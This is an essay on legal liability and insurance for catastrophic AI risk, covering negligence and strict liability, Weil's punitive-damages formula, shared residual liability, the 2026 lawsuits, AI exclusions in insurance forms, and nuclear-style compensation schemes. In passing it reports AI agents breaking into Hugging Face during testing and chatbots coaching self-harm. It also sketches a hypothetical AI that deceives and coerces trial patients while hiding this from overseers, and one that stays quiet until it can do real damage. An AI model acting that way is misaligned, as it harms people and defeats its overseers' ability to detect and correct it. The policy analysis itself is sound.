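Only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its duty of care has gaps. The duty covers injury and property damage, but financial loss and distress only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer.

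Product liability would help some victims, because they could point to a defect in the product instead of investigating the company's conduct. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit that included product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026. But product liability applies to things a company sells or distributes. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, not selling them, so product liability would probably not have helped Hugging Face.

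Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were not careless. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI with keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, which courts already hold to this standard. The comparison may not persuade a judge. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from the buyer's misuse. An influential summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use from strict liability, and dangerous AI models may soon be common.

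Legal scholars disagree about whether strict liability is worth pushing for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that negligence only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new ones, because they have to pay for harm however careful they were. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can require more than Weil suggests, because releasing a model despite a serious danger can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury would probably be unsympathetic to that defence.

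Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it charges a developer for all the harm it does without paying it for the benefits it gives away. In the first section's invented example, a developer that had to pay for all $50bn of expected harm would cancel the release, although society as a whole would gain $10bn from it. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would still make its model refuse any request that somebody might misuse. Limiting strict liability to especially dangerous abilities would help, but the line is hard to draw, because a model that can find flaws in software can be used both to attack a power company and to find the flaw in Brotli before a criminal does.

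The European Union has no liability law specifically for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a careless developer had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own law. A separate directive on product liability passed in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, a producer can usually avoid liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the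 defect, which may often be true of frontier AI.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article, and his argument is short enough to give here. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm H. Society wants to keep the total cost, x + p(x)H, as low as possible. But a firm with assets A can lose only A, so under strict liability it minimises

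x + p(x) · min(H, A)

When the harm is smaller than the firm's assets, the firm and society want the same amount of care. Once the harm is larger, H drops out of the firm's calculation. For a firm worth $1tn and an accident with a 1% chance, the sums are:

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| $1tn | $10bn | $10bn |
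| $5tn | $50bn | $10bn |
| $16tn | $160bn | $10bn |

The figure in the last row is about what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate of $16tn for that cost.

The firm still has some reason to make an accident less likely, since halving the chance saves it $5bn. But it has no financial reason to make the accident smaller unless it can get the harm below $1tn. Suppose it could release a model to a few vetted laboratories, with a 1% chance of $1tn of harm, or to everybody, with a 1% chance of $5tn. If the wider release earns $2bn more, the firm will choose it, and the expected harm to society rises by $40bn.

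As Ramakrishnan points out, a negligence rule can do better here because a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the narrower release makes a jury more likely to find that the firm was careful, each ten-percentage-point increase in that likelihood is worth $1bn to the firm. An increase of more than 20 points would outweigh the $2bn.

But negligence doesn't solve the problem. Another of his examples has a developer with $5bn in assets, a possible disaster costing $200bn, and three safety programmes to choose from. He does not work out the totals, which are:

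| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Firm's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the firm picks the basic programme. If courts excuse any firm that has the advanced programme, this firm will buy it for $50m and owe no damages, because that is less than the $60m it would otherwise expect to pay. Society would prefer the comprehensive programme, but no court can induce this firm to buy it, because it costs $200m and the firm expects to lose only $100m even if it takes no precautions. If courts excused only firms with the comprehensive programme, this firm would still choose the basic one.

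Actual frontier developers are much richer than that. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2tn on its first day of trading, the journalist Moran reports, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn. Victims could never collect $2tn, because most of that value depends on expected future profits, which investors would revise sharply down after a catastrophe. The owners would still lose that value, so the prospect of ruin may do far more to deter a company than to compensate victims.

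Limited liability protects the owners beyond that point. Shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, victims usually could not claim Amazon's or Alphabet's other assets. A founder who had already sold some shares would keep the proceeds.

A firm already facing ruin may become more reckless, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a firm has $100bn and expects a court to award $150bn against it. Before the judgment, it could release a product with a 20% chance of earning $100bn and an 80% chance of causing another $500bn of harm. Its owners will end up with nothing if it does nothing, but the gamble gives them a 20% chance of keeping $50bn. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make directors and senior managers personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent evaluators.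 Even a founder's $21bn would compensate few of the victims, but personal liability would threaten the people who make the decision.

### Harm that never reaches a court

Even if a developer can pay, a claimant in a negligence case has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the claimant must show that the extra month would have prevented the harm, though perhaps nobody knows what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be lenient about this, as they have been in cases about missing safety warnings, where judges often let juries assume that the victim would have read and obeyed the warning.

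Leniency helps less when nobody can tell which model did the damage. If a criminal attacks a hospital through a developer's own service, the developer's records may show it, but there may be no records if the criminal downloaded a free model and ran it at home. A developer who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release models for download, even though this is more dangerous. Lawsuits can also discourage testing, because a company that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence that it knew, which may lead to higher damages later.

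Some harms, such as misinformation and election interference, are too diffuse for anyone to sue over (Weil, 2024, *The limits of liability*). Weil also describes a scenario in which Meta releases a model for free, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that hurts somebody. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would make it pay. Developers abroad may have no assets that a court can seize. Governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits, so the threat of damages would lose most of its force if states took over the leading AI companies.

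Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could stop the courts from working. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages leave out most of the risk, even if the courts handle all other cases well.

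### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He would hold them strictly liable for the harm their dangerous systems cause. If a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far more, the developer would also pay punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge for the catastrophe that might have happened, because nobody could collect damages after an actual catastrophe. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and he would like legislatures to announce the rules before the first big case, so that developers know what they would owe.

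He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10m. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, so each patient receives another $20m.

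The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is the punitive award to one claimant. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. C_P is the claimant's compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. Each claimant's share of the punitive damages therefore starts out equal to his or her share of the compensatory damages.

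The last fraction adjusts that share by how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. E_P is an elasticity, which equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity over all the injuries.

Suppose the same system also made billing errors that cost another hundred patients $100,000 each. Fixing these errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so their elasticity is 0.2, compared with 1 for the deception. The average is 0.6, so each deceived patient now receives about $16.7m in punitive damages and each overcharged patient about $3.3m. The total is still $2bn, but most of it is for the deception, which is the more dangerous fault.

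Weil defines C_T as expected harm, but then suggests that a jury could simply use the harm the system actually did, which produces the $2bn in the clinical trial example. But a developer deciding whether to use the system doesn't know whether the trial will go wrong. If the chance of that is 10%, the developer expects to pay only $200m for a risk that costs society $2bn. Charging it for the whole risk requires C_T to be an average over everything that might have happened, including the 90% of cases in which no patient is hurt. This lowers C_T from $10m to $1m and raises the award to each deceived patient from $20m to $200m. Weil's purpose requires the higher award, but it is much harder to imagine a court granting it.

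Courts would struggle to award even $20m, which is 200 times the compensation. American law normally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone can deter too little, that some precedents allow high multiples, and that courts or legislatures could change the rules. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution, so the due process limit may be the most serious legal objection to his plan.

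Another objection is that juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. AI researchers disagree so widely about the chance of the worst outcomes that each side in a lawsuit could easily find a sincere expert to support its estimate. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased, since a developer looking ahead cares about the average award. But if the high awards would bankrupt the developer, the average amount it expects to pay is less than the expected harm.

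He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and must do so before any system has failed. This is a better reply, though regulators have an easier question to answer. To require a test, they need to know only that it is worth its cost, whereas a jury must put a figure on the whole risk. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs from a checklist that a system showed. Weil told Filan that he found the formula arbitrary and that many of the signs would be matters of degree.

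The formula largely guards against another possible response, in which a developer prevents only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. If the developer in the clinical trial had cut the number of injured patients from 100 to ten without making a catastrophe any less likely, it would have saved $9m in compensation but still owed $2bn in punitive damages. Weil admits one exception, that a developer who eliminates every compensable injury pays nothing. Preventing each injury before the last therefore saves $100,000, while preventing or hiding the last one saves more than $2bn.

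The exception is closely related to the limit Weil concedes most readily, which is that his plan does not work if catastrophes come without warning shots (small failures that reveal a larger danger). A system clever enough to wait until it could do real damage would cause no injuries to patients and no lawsuits before then. Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect this. Today's AI agents misbehaved visibly in the summer of 2026, but that is only partial reassurance, because more capable ones might not.

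Punitive damages can also exceed what a developer is able to pay. At $1m for each of eight billion lives, the damages for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $8bn, which a rich developer could afford, but for a 1% chance they would be $80tn. A firm worth $1tn could pay in full only if the chance of extinction were no more than about 1 in 8,000, and that limit would be lower still if the warning shot was unlikely. The plan could therefore work well for small risks taken by large companies. If the risks are as high as many AI researchers believe, developers would again reach the point at which adding more danger doesn't increase what they pay.

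### Making rivals pay the rest

In the legal journal Lawfare, Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He took the idea from the associations through which American insurers pay a bankrupt insurer's customers.

Suppose five developers are worth $1tn each. One is the developer from the first section, which skipped $15bn of testing because halving the chance of a $5tn disaster was worth only $5bn to it. Under shared residual liability, a disaster would ruin all five, so the testing is worth $5bn to each and $25bn in total. They could split the cost at $3bn each, and all five would be better off.

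They would still have to make that bargain, because the responsible firm would lose $1tn either way and so its own incentive has not changed. Each of the others would prefer to let the rest pay, although five companies could reach an agreement more easily than five thousand.

Developers would also need to know what their rivals were doing. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems because OpenAI gave them access, which it would be very unlikely to give Google. The developers would most likely hire outside inspectors they all trusted. That would be a real improvement, and it is close to the first step in Amodei's essay.

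Collusion is also a serious possibility. If five companies agree to test every new model for three months before selling it, they may be making the world safer, protecting their profits from current models, or quite possibly both. Friedman thinks sincere cooperation on safety would survive a challenge under competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need to cover testing and accident reports, but not prices or the admission of new firms. A start-up with little money would add to the established firms' liability, so they would have an honest reason to keep it out besides wanting less competition.

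Without cooperation, shared residual liability could make a race worse. Under ordinary liability, a developer has a reason to wait, because it avoids the damages if its rival goes first and the rival's model causes a disaster. Shared liability removes that reason because both developers pay no matter which goes first. The damages then cancel out when a developer decides whether to wait, as the cost of disaster did in Tan's model.

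Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each firm is, as measured by its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a company that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before. The formula would also need a measure of care, perhaps the results of independent audits. He is more convincing on the worry that firms would grow careless once others had to pay. The responsible firm would have to lose everything before its rivals paid anything, so it would have no less to fear than it does today. He would consider relaxing that rule for a firm on the verge of an important safety discovery, which seems unwise, since every developer would claim to be close to one.

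The fund might also be empty when people needed it. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably wreck the share prices of the rest, so five firms worth $5tn might be worth very little within days. Friedman himself says the scheme does nothing unless courts first find somebody liable.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop the leading developers before a catastrophe happened. The Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX. The groups allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks and know they cannot reliably control it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of the groups'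 evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's 2025 remark that AI had a 25% chance of turning out disastrously.

Advocacy groups suing large AI companies want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models, Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. The order would also forbid work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Because the groups are asking for an order rather than damages, the remedy doesn't depend on how much the companies could afford to pay.

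Their legal grounds are less secure. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The unfair practices law requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The groups say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, but that loss is small compared with their request to halt an industry. A judge may well decide that legislators should choose whether to halt it.

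State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled when Hindustan Times reported on the case in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties, and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values.

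Most claims for damages so far concern individual tragedies. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company cut short its safety testing to beat a rival to market. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Courts are good at handling this kind of dispute because there is an identifiable victim, a record of the conversation and a defendant who can pay.

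Legislators have mostly been thinking about the same kind of harm. These are some of the measures:

| Measure | Status | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Passed in 2025 | Defendants cannot escape by saying that the AI acted on its own |
| California's SB 243 | Passed in 2025 | People can sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Proposed in 2025 | Would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for products |
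| RISE Act, US Senate | Proposed in 2025 | Would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published enough about their models |
| Florida's SB 482 | Proposed in 2026 | Would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation by companion chatbots |

None of these deals with a catastrophe that a developer could not pay for. California and New York have also passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety procedures, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws could strengthen negligence claims, because a claimant can point to a published procedure that the developer failed to follow.

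Boston 25 News reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. But a new federal law intended to make developers safer could relieve them of some of their current liability, because judges sometimes interpret federal safety rules as replacing the right to sue under state law, even when Congress has not said so. Congress could prevent this by adding the kind of clause that Weil recommended to Filan, stating that the right to sue remains.

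## Can insurance put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

A developer that causes a disaster can pay its victims only what it owns, and it may not think much about them until they sue. Liability insurance could help with both problems. An insurer promises to pay victims more than the developer could, and it charges the developer a yearly premium before anything goes wrong. If the premium depends on how dangerous the models are, the developer has a reason to make them safer now. But the insurer has to set the premium and have enough money to pay the claims, and both are difficult when the risk is catastrophic.

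### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose 10,000 shopkeepers each have a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost $1m. An insurer that covers them all expects about 100 fires a year, or $100m of claims. If the fires are independent, there will hardly ever be more than 130, so the insurer needs only about $30m on top of the premiums to be safe.

Now suppose the shops are so close together that one fire would burn them all down, and that the chance of this is 1% a year. The average yearly loss is still $100m, but the insurer must have $10bn ready to cover the fire. If investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, total premiums have to rise from about $102m to more than $800m, although no shopkeeper faces more risk than before.

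Independence is one of six conditions that Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, adapt from a classic list of 1982. An ordinary claim against a business meets most of them, and a catastrophe meets few:

| Condition | A chatbot invents a refund policy | A model helps somebody start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is accidental | Yes | For the developer, but not for the criminal |
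| Insurers can estimate the odds and the size | Roughly | Only by judgement |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | No |
| The largest possible loss is bearable | Yes | No |
| Customers can afford the premium | Yes | Only for part of the loss |
| Cover does not make customers reckless | Usually, if they pay part of each loss | Only if the insurer can inspect the developer |

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. Even small claims like this stop being independent if the fault lies in a model that thousands of companies use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of business use. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at a single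 company. He said they could not price a failure in a shared model that set off thousands of claims at once.

Insurers usually estimate odds from past claims, but past claims involving AI go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. By their estimate, recorded incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data noisy. Over the same period, the worst incidents grew more serious, from invented refunds to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer worried about catastrophe should care more about this growing severity than about the falling incident rate, because one enormous claim can cost more than thousands of small ones.

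The same report predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than about $50bn and almost none for anything larger. By comparison, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150bn in today's money. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable. That makes his admission that so much of the risk is uninsurable somewhat more credible.

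Insurers can protect themselves by limiting what they pay. An insurer could sell a developer $1bn of cover against a disaster of any size, but that is only 0.02% of the $5tn disaster in the first section's example. If that disaster had a 1% chance of happening, a fair premium would be $10m while the expected harm to outsiders would be $50bn, so the insured developer would still pay for almost none of the risk.

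### What insurers did in 2026

Most American insurers build their business policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, new ISO forms came into effect that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures somebody or damages their property. Three of them matter most:

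| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products already sold and work already finished |

The forms define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which includes nearly every chatbot. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. If a builder uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and that estimate contributes to an accident, the broadest form could leave the builder without cover for it.

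Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the forms. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that a co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. His company gains if they do. In July 2026, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the forms said he did not know the number, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

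Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, a marketplace, counted 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. These are state-level records, so an insurer that files in 40 states can account for 40 of them. Seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI filings in the first months of the year, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. An insurer may also file a form and never use it. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. Insurers are pulling back from covering AI, but the 2,369 records in force are a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover.

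A business whose policy doesn't mention AI may still have cover for losses caused by AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a crash by a self-driving vehicle often falls under an ordinary liability policy, and discrimination by a hiring tool may fall under employment cover. Some insurers also sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against models becoming less accurate. But Rosanes reports that contractors have no standard replacement for the cover that the exclusions remove, and when Testudo announced its policy, it did not plan to cover companies that develop generative AI.

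The essay *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should demand better practices from their customers, as they already do for computer security, instead of excluding AI. That is good advice for ordinary claims, since an airline, for example, can test its chatbot before passengers use it. But the airline can do little about a hidden flaw in the underlying model. If such a flaw caused harm, the insurer would face claims from careful and careless customers alike.

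Trout and colleagues think insurers should exclude catastrophic AI risk now, while there is time to arrange an alternative. After the 2001 attacks, insurers that had covered terrorism at no extra charge suddenly refused to cover it. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and building projects stopped until the government intervened. Until an alternative is in place for AI, though, the exclusions would leave more of the victims' losses uninsured.

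Anthropic warned investors about the same gap in its October 2026 prospectus. It said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning alone proves little, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, but it agrees with what insurers are saying.

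### The nuclear precedent

Insurers have covered a potentially catastrophic technology before. In the 1950s, American electricity companies refused to build nuclear power plants until somebody limited what an accident could cost them. Congress did so in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now arranges compensation in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, in return for yearly premiums | About $500m |
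| Second | All reactor owners, after an accident | About $15bn |
| Anything above | The government, if Congress votes the money | Not fixed |

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13bn, which was correct until a 2023 inflation adjustment. Each owner can now be charged about $158m per reactor, which comes to about $15bn across the country's roughly 95 reactors. The second layer works much like Friedman's proposal to make AI developers pay for one another's disasters, except that the owners owe nothing more once the first two layers run out. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but sets no money aside for it.

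Critics call that limit a subsidy. Suppose the country has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $300bn of harm. The two layers would pay about $15.5bn, and victims and taxpayers would bear the other $284.5bn. Cover for that part would be worth about $28m a year, and the industry gets it for nothing. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the cover would be worth about $285m a year.

Defenders reply that no owner could pay $300bn anyway. If the company responsible were worth $10bn, victims suing under ordinary law would collect at most $10bn, whereas the act gives them $15.5bn because other owners contribute. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest net revenue. This point is weak, because an insurer can collect premiums for decades and still charge too little for a disaster that has not happened yet.

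Both sides are largely right. A limit on liability may get victims more money than they would otherwise receive, but it might also let a company worth $10bn that caused the accident pay only a few hundred million dollars in damages and keep much of its wealth. The limit therefore weakens the company's reason to be careful.

The other owners have a strong reason to watch that company, because they would share the cost of an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute, after its warnings were ignored, once took them to a company's board and to the government regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs. Serious accidents have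 since become much rarer, but government inspectors also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

The nuclear experience is most encouraging about pricing. Trout and colleagues say that insurers' estimates were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very little data, because engineers could study how a reactor might fail. But unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied and run elsewhere. The nuclear industry is also large enough to share the cost of an accident. Five AI developers paying $158m each would raise only $0.8bn. To match the second layer of nuclear cover, they would have to pay $3bn each. Companies worth hundreds of billions could afford that, but the total of $15bn would still cover very little of the damage from a global disaster.

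### When does insurance make people more careful?

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. It would cover what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance up to that limit. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim from the developer but not from a customer who had used the model.

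He defends the limit by pointing out that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays. A limit well above the developer's own wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available than there is now. He doubts that raising the limit far beyond, say, $200bn would make anyone more careful. It would mostly raise premiums so much that developers did less.

This objection is weaker than Trout suggests, because doing less may be the right response to a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce. The $200bn limit is also about four times what private insurers could manage, according to his later report, so either it would have to fall or someone else would have to provide most of the cover.

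He has a better argument for making insurance compulsory. The developers who move fastest are probably those who most underestimate the danger, so they are the least likely to buy cover voluntarily. A compulsory premium would make them pay according to someone else's estimate of the danger.

Insurance can also make an insured company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Take the previous section's $3m test, which would halve a 1% chance of a $1bn accident. The table compares a developer that could pay for the accident with one that has only $400m to lose:

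| What the developer saves by testing | No insurance | Full cover at a fixed price | Full cover that is cheaper after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that can pay $1bn | $5m, so it tests | $0, so it does not | $5m, so it tests |
| Developer with $400m | $2m, so it does not | $0, so it does not | $5m, so it tests |

For the richer developer, badly priced insurance doubles the chance of an accident, while well-priced insurance leaves it unchanged. For the poorer developer, well-priced insurance halves the chance. Insurance therefore helps most when a company otherwise has too little reason to be careful and the insurer can tell whether it has been careful.

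Trout (2025) reaches roughly that conclusion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which collects examples of insurers' successes and failures. Insurers have reduced harm by inspecting customers, funding safety research and refusing to cover bad practices. They have increased it by charging too little to win business, failing to check what customers do, and encouraging customers to comply only on paper or hide evidence that might help somebody sue.

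Trout expects insurance to help less with small risks and faulty products, because a company that sells bad products loses customers anyway. He expects it to help more with catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, because customers do little to punish companies for those risks in advance and overconfident founders tend to ignore them.

Frontier AI fits that description well. But Trout does not think insurers will reduce the risk by themselves, and he warns against broadly requiring developers to carry some insurance for everything, because insurers would then compete for the easy business and have little reason to study catastrophes. He would require cover specifically for catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. He would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an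 insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk.

A mutual insurer with five members would have time to study each of them, and every member would lose money if another were reckless. But the members would also own the insurer, and they would all want low premiums and lenient inspections. A strict regulator discouraged this among nuclear companies, but AI developers in 2026 mostly have no such regulator. Trout's conclusions rest on economic theory and on other industries, since no such insurer yet exists for AI.

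### The government as insurer of last resort

When private insurers cannot cover a disaster, governments usually end up paying for some of it, even if they said they wouldn't. A government that will have to rescue people anyway might as well charge for doing so. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and how dangerous experts think such a run is.

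Under the nuclear scheme, the government's fee depended on how much power a plant could produce, so, as Trout observes, an owner could not lower it by running the plant more safely. He wants a fee that falls when AI developers reduce the risk. Somebody would then have to estimate that risk, and the people who know most about it are often the ones who would have to pay the fee.

His solution is to survey experts, including developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say a training run has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, but the experts had predicted, on average, that 15% would. That answer scores ln(30/15), or about 0.69, and the opposite answer scores ln(70/85), or about −0.19.

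The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. An honest expert therefore has reason to expect that her answer will be more common than the group predicts, and she does best by giving it, as long as she believes that most of the others are honest too. A developer has an obvious reason to lie, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its own fee. It could still lie to lower its rivals' fees, and they could do the same for it, so he also wants heavy fines for collusion.

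The method rewards honesty and effort, but honest experts can still be wrong. The AI Impacts surveys showed that researchers' answers about AI change a great deal with the wording of the question, and the fee would change with those answers. The fee would be $1bn for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10tn disaster. For the same chance of extinction, it would be $800bn even if each of eight billion lives were valued at only $1m, and a fee that high amounts to a ban. Whoever chose the questions and the value of a life would largely decide whether anyone could train a model.

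Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with wide support. If several developers contribute to a project, the government raises its total funding to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. Five developers who give $1m each would produce a project with $25m, of which the government pays $20m. One developer that gives $5m alone gets nothing extra. The formula favours research that helps everybody, which is also the kind that a single developer has least reason to fund.

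Because the government collects the fee in advance, the scheme could discourage even activities that risk extinction. For that risk, however, the scheme is not really insurance. Trout says one could also see the fee as a Pigouvian tax (a tax equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders), and that is the more accurate description.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also look for money outside the insurance industry. Buyers of a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens and earn extra interest if it does not. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

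Suppose a developer wants $100m of cover for a year. Hedge funds and other specialist investors put $100m into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors $12m. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, called the trigger, the $100m goes towards compensation. Otherwise, the investors get it back at the end of the year.

The trigger might be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but could take years. It might instead be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more computing power than a set limit. That would pay out quickly, but perhaps for an event that did no harm. The trigger could also be total losses from AI across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but lets a careless developer share the consequences with careful ones.

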